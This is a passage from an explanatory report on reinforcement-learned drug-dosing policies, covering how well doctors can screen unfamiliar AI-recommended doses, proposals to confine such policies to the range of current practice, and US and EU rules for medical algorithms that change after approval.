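To improve on current practice, these policies must sometimes recommend doses that doctors wouldn't have chosen. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". The policy can't improve treatment if doctors reject every unfamiliar dose, but if they accept unfamiliar doses on trust, they will also accept the harmful ones.

How much this matters depends on how well doctors can tell good doses from harmful ones. Suppose a policy disagrees with doctors 100 times. In 90 cases its dose is better and gains 1 point, and in the other 10 it is harmful and loses 20 points. Following all the advice loses 110 points overall. If doctors stop 29% of the good doses and 83% of the harmful ones, as in the simulation, the advice gains about 30 points. If they still stop 29% of the good doses but fewer than about 68% of the harmful ones, the advice does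 more harm than good.

The simulation's rates are probably too favourable for this purpose. Its harmful doses were extreme, and its safe doses were not chosen to be surprising improvements. In practice, doctors might stop many more good but unusual doses and miss harmful doses that look ordinary.

One answer is to limit the policy to the range of doses over which doctors already disagree. Festor and colleagues found that doctors given the same information about a patient chose widely varying doses before seeing any advice. Within that range there is a reasonable case for equipoise, and a randomised trial could show whether the policy's choices help. An automatic block could reject doses outside the range without relying on a tired doctor to notice them. Doses beyond current practice would need stronger evidence than a high value estimate.

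A trial would also have to compare patients' outcomes, because measuring how often a policy agrees with doctors doesn't show which is right when they disagree. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney injury alert system that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse in real use.

### Rules for algorithms that change after approval

Regulators approve a particular version of a device, but a policy that improves with experience keeps changing. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying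 again. The agency's final guidance, issued in December 2024, covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people install.

Such a plan could suit a company that retrains an insulin policy every few months and releases each new version only if it passes fixed safety tests. A plan for a policy that keeps exploring on each patient would be much harder to write, because the company would have to specify in advance how far the doses could change and how it would catch a bad change before it harmed the patient.

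In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of higher-risk devices to get a notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an allowance similar to the American one for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance, and that were part of the original assessment, don't count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment under that Act. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both laws, so a manufacturer would need to check the text now in force.

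### Reported injuries

Moore and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reported no injuries from reinforcement-learned doses in their trials, but the trials covered only 31 people, all under close supervision. Rare accidents and harm in ordinary use would be more likely to appear in regulators' incident databases, manufacturers' complaint files or court records than in published trials. Even a thorough search of those records could miss a case, because an incident report can name the device and describe the injury without stating how the software learned to choose the dose.
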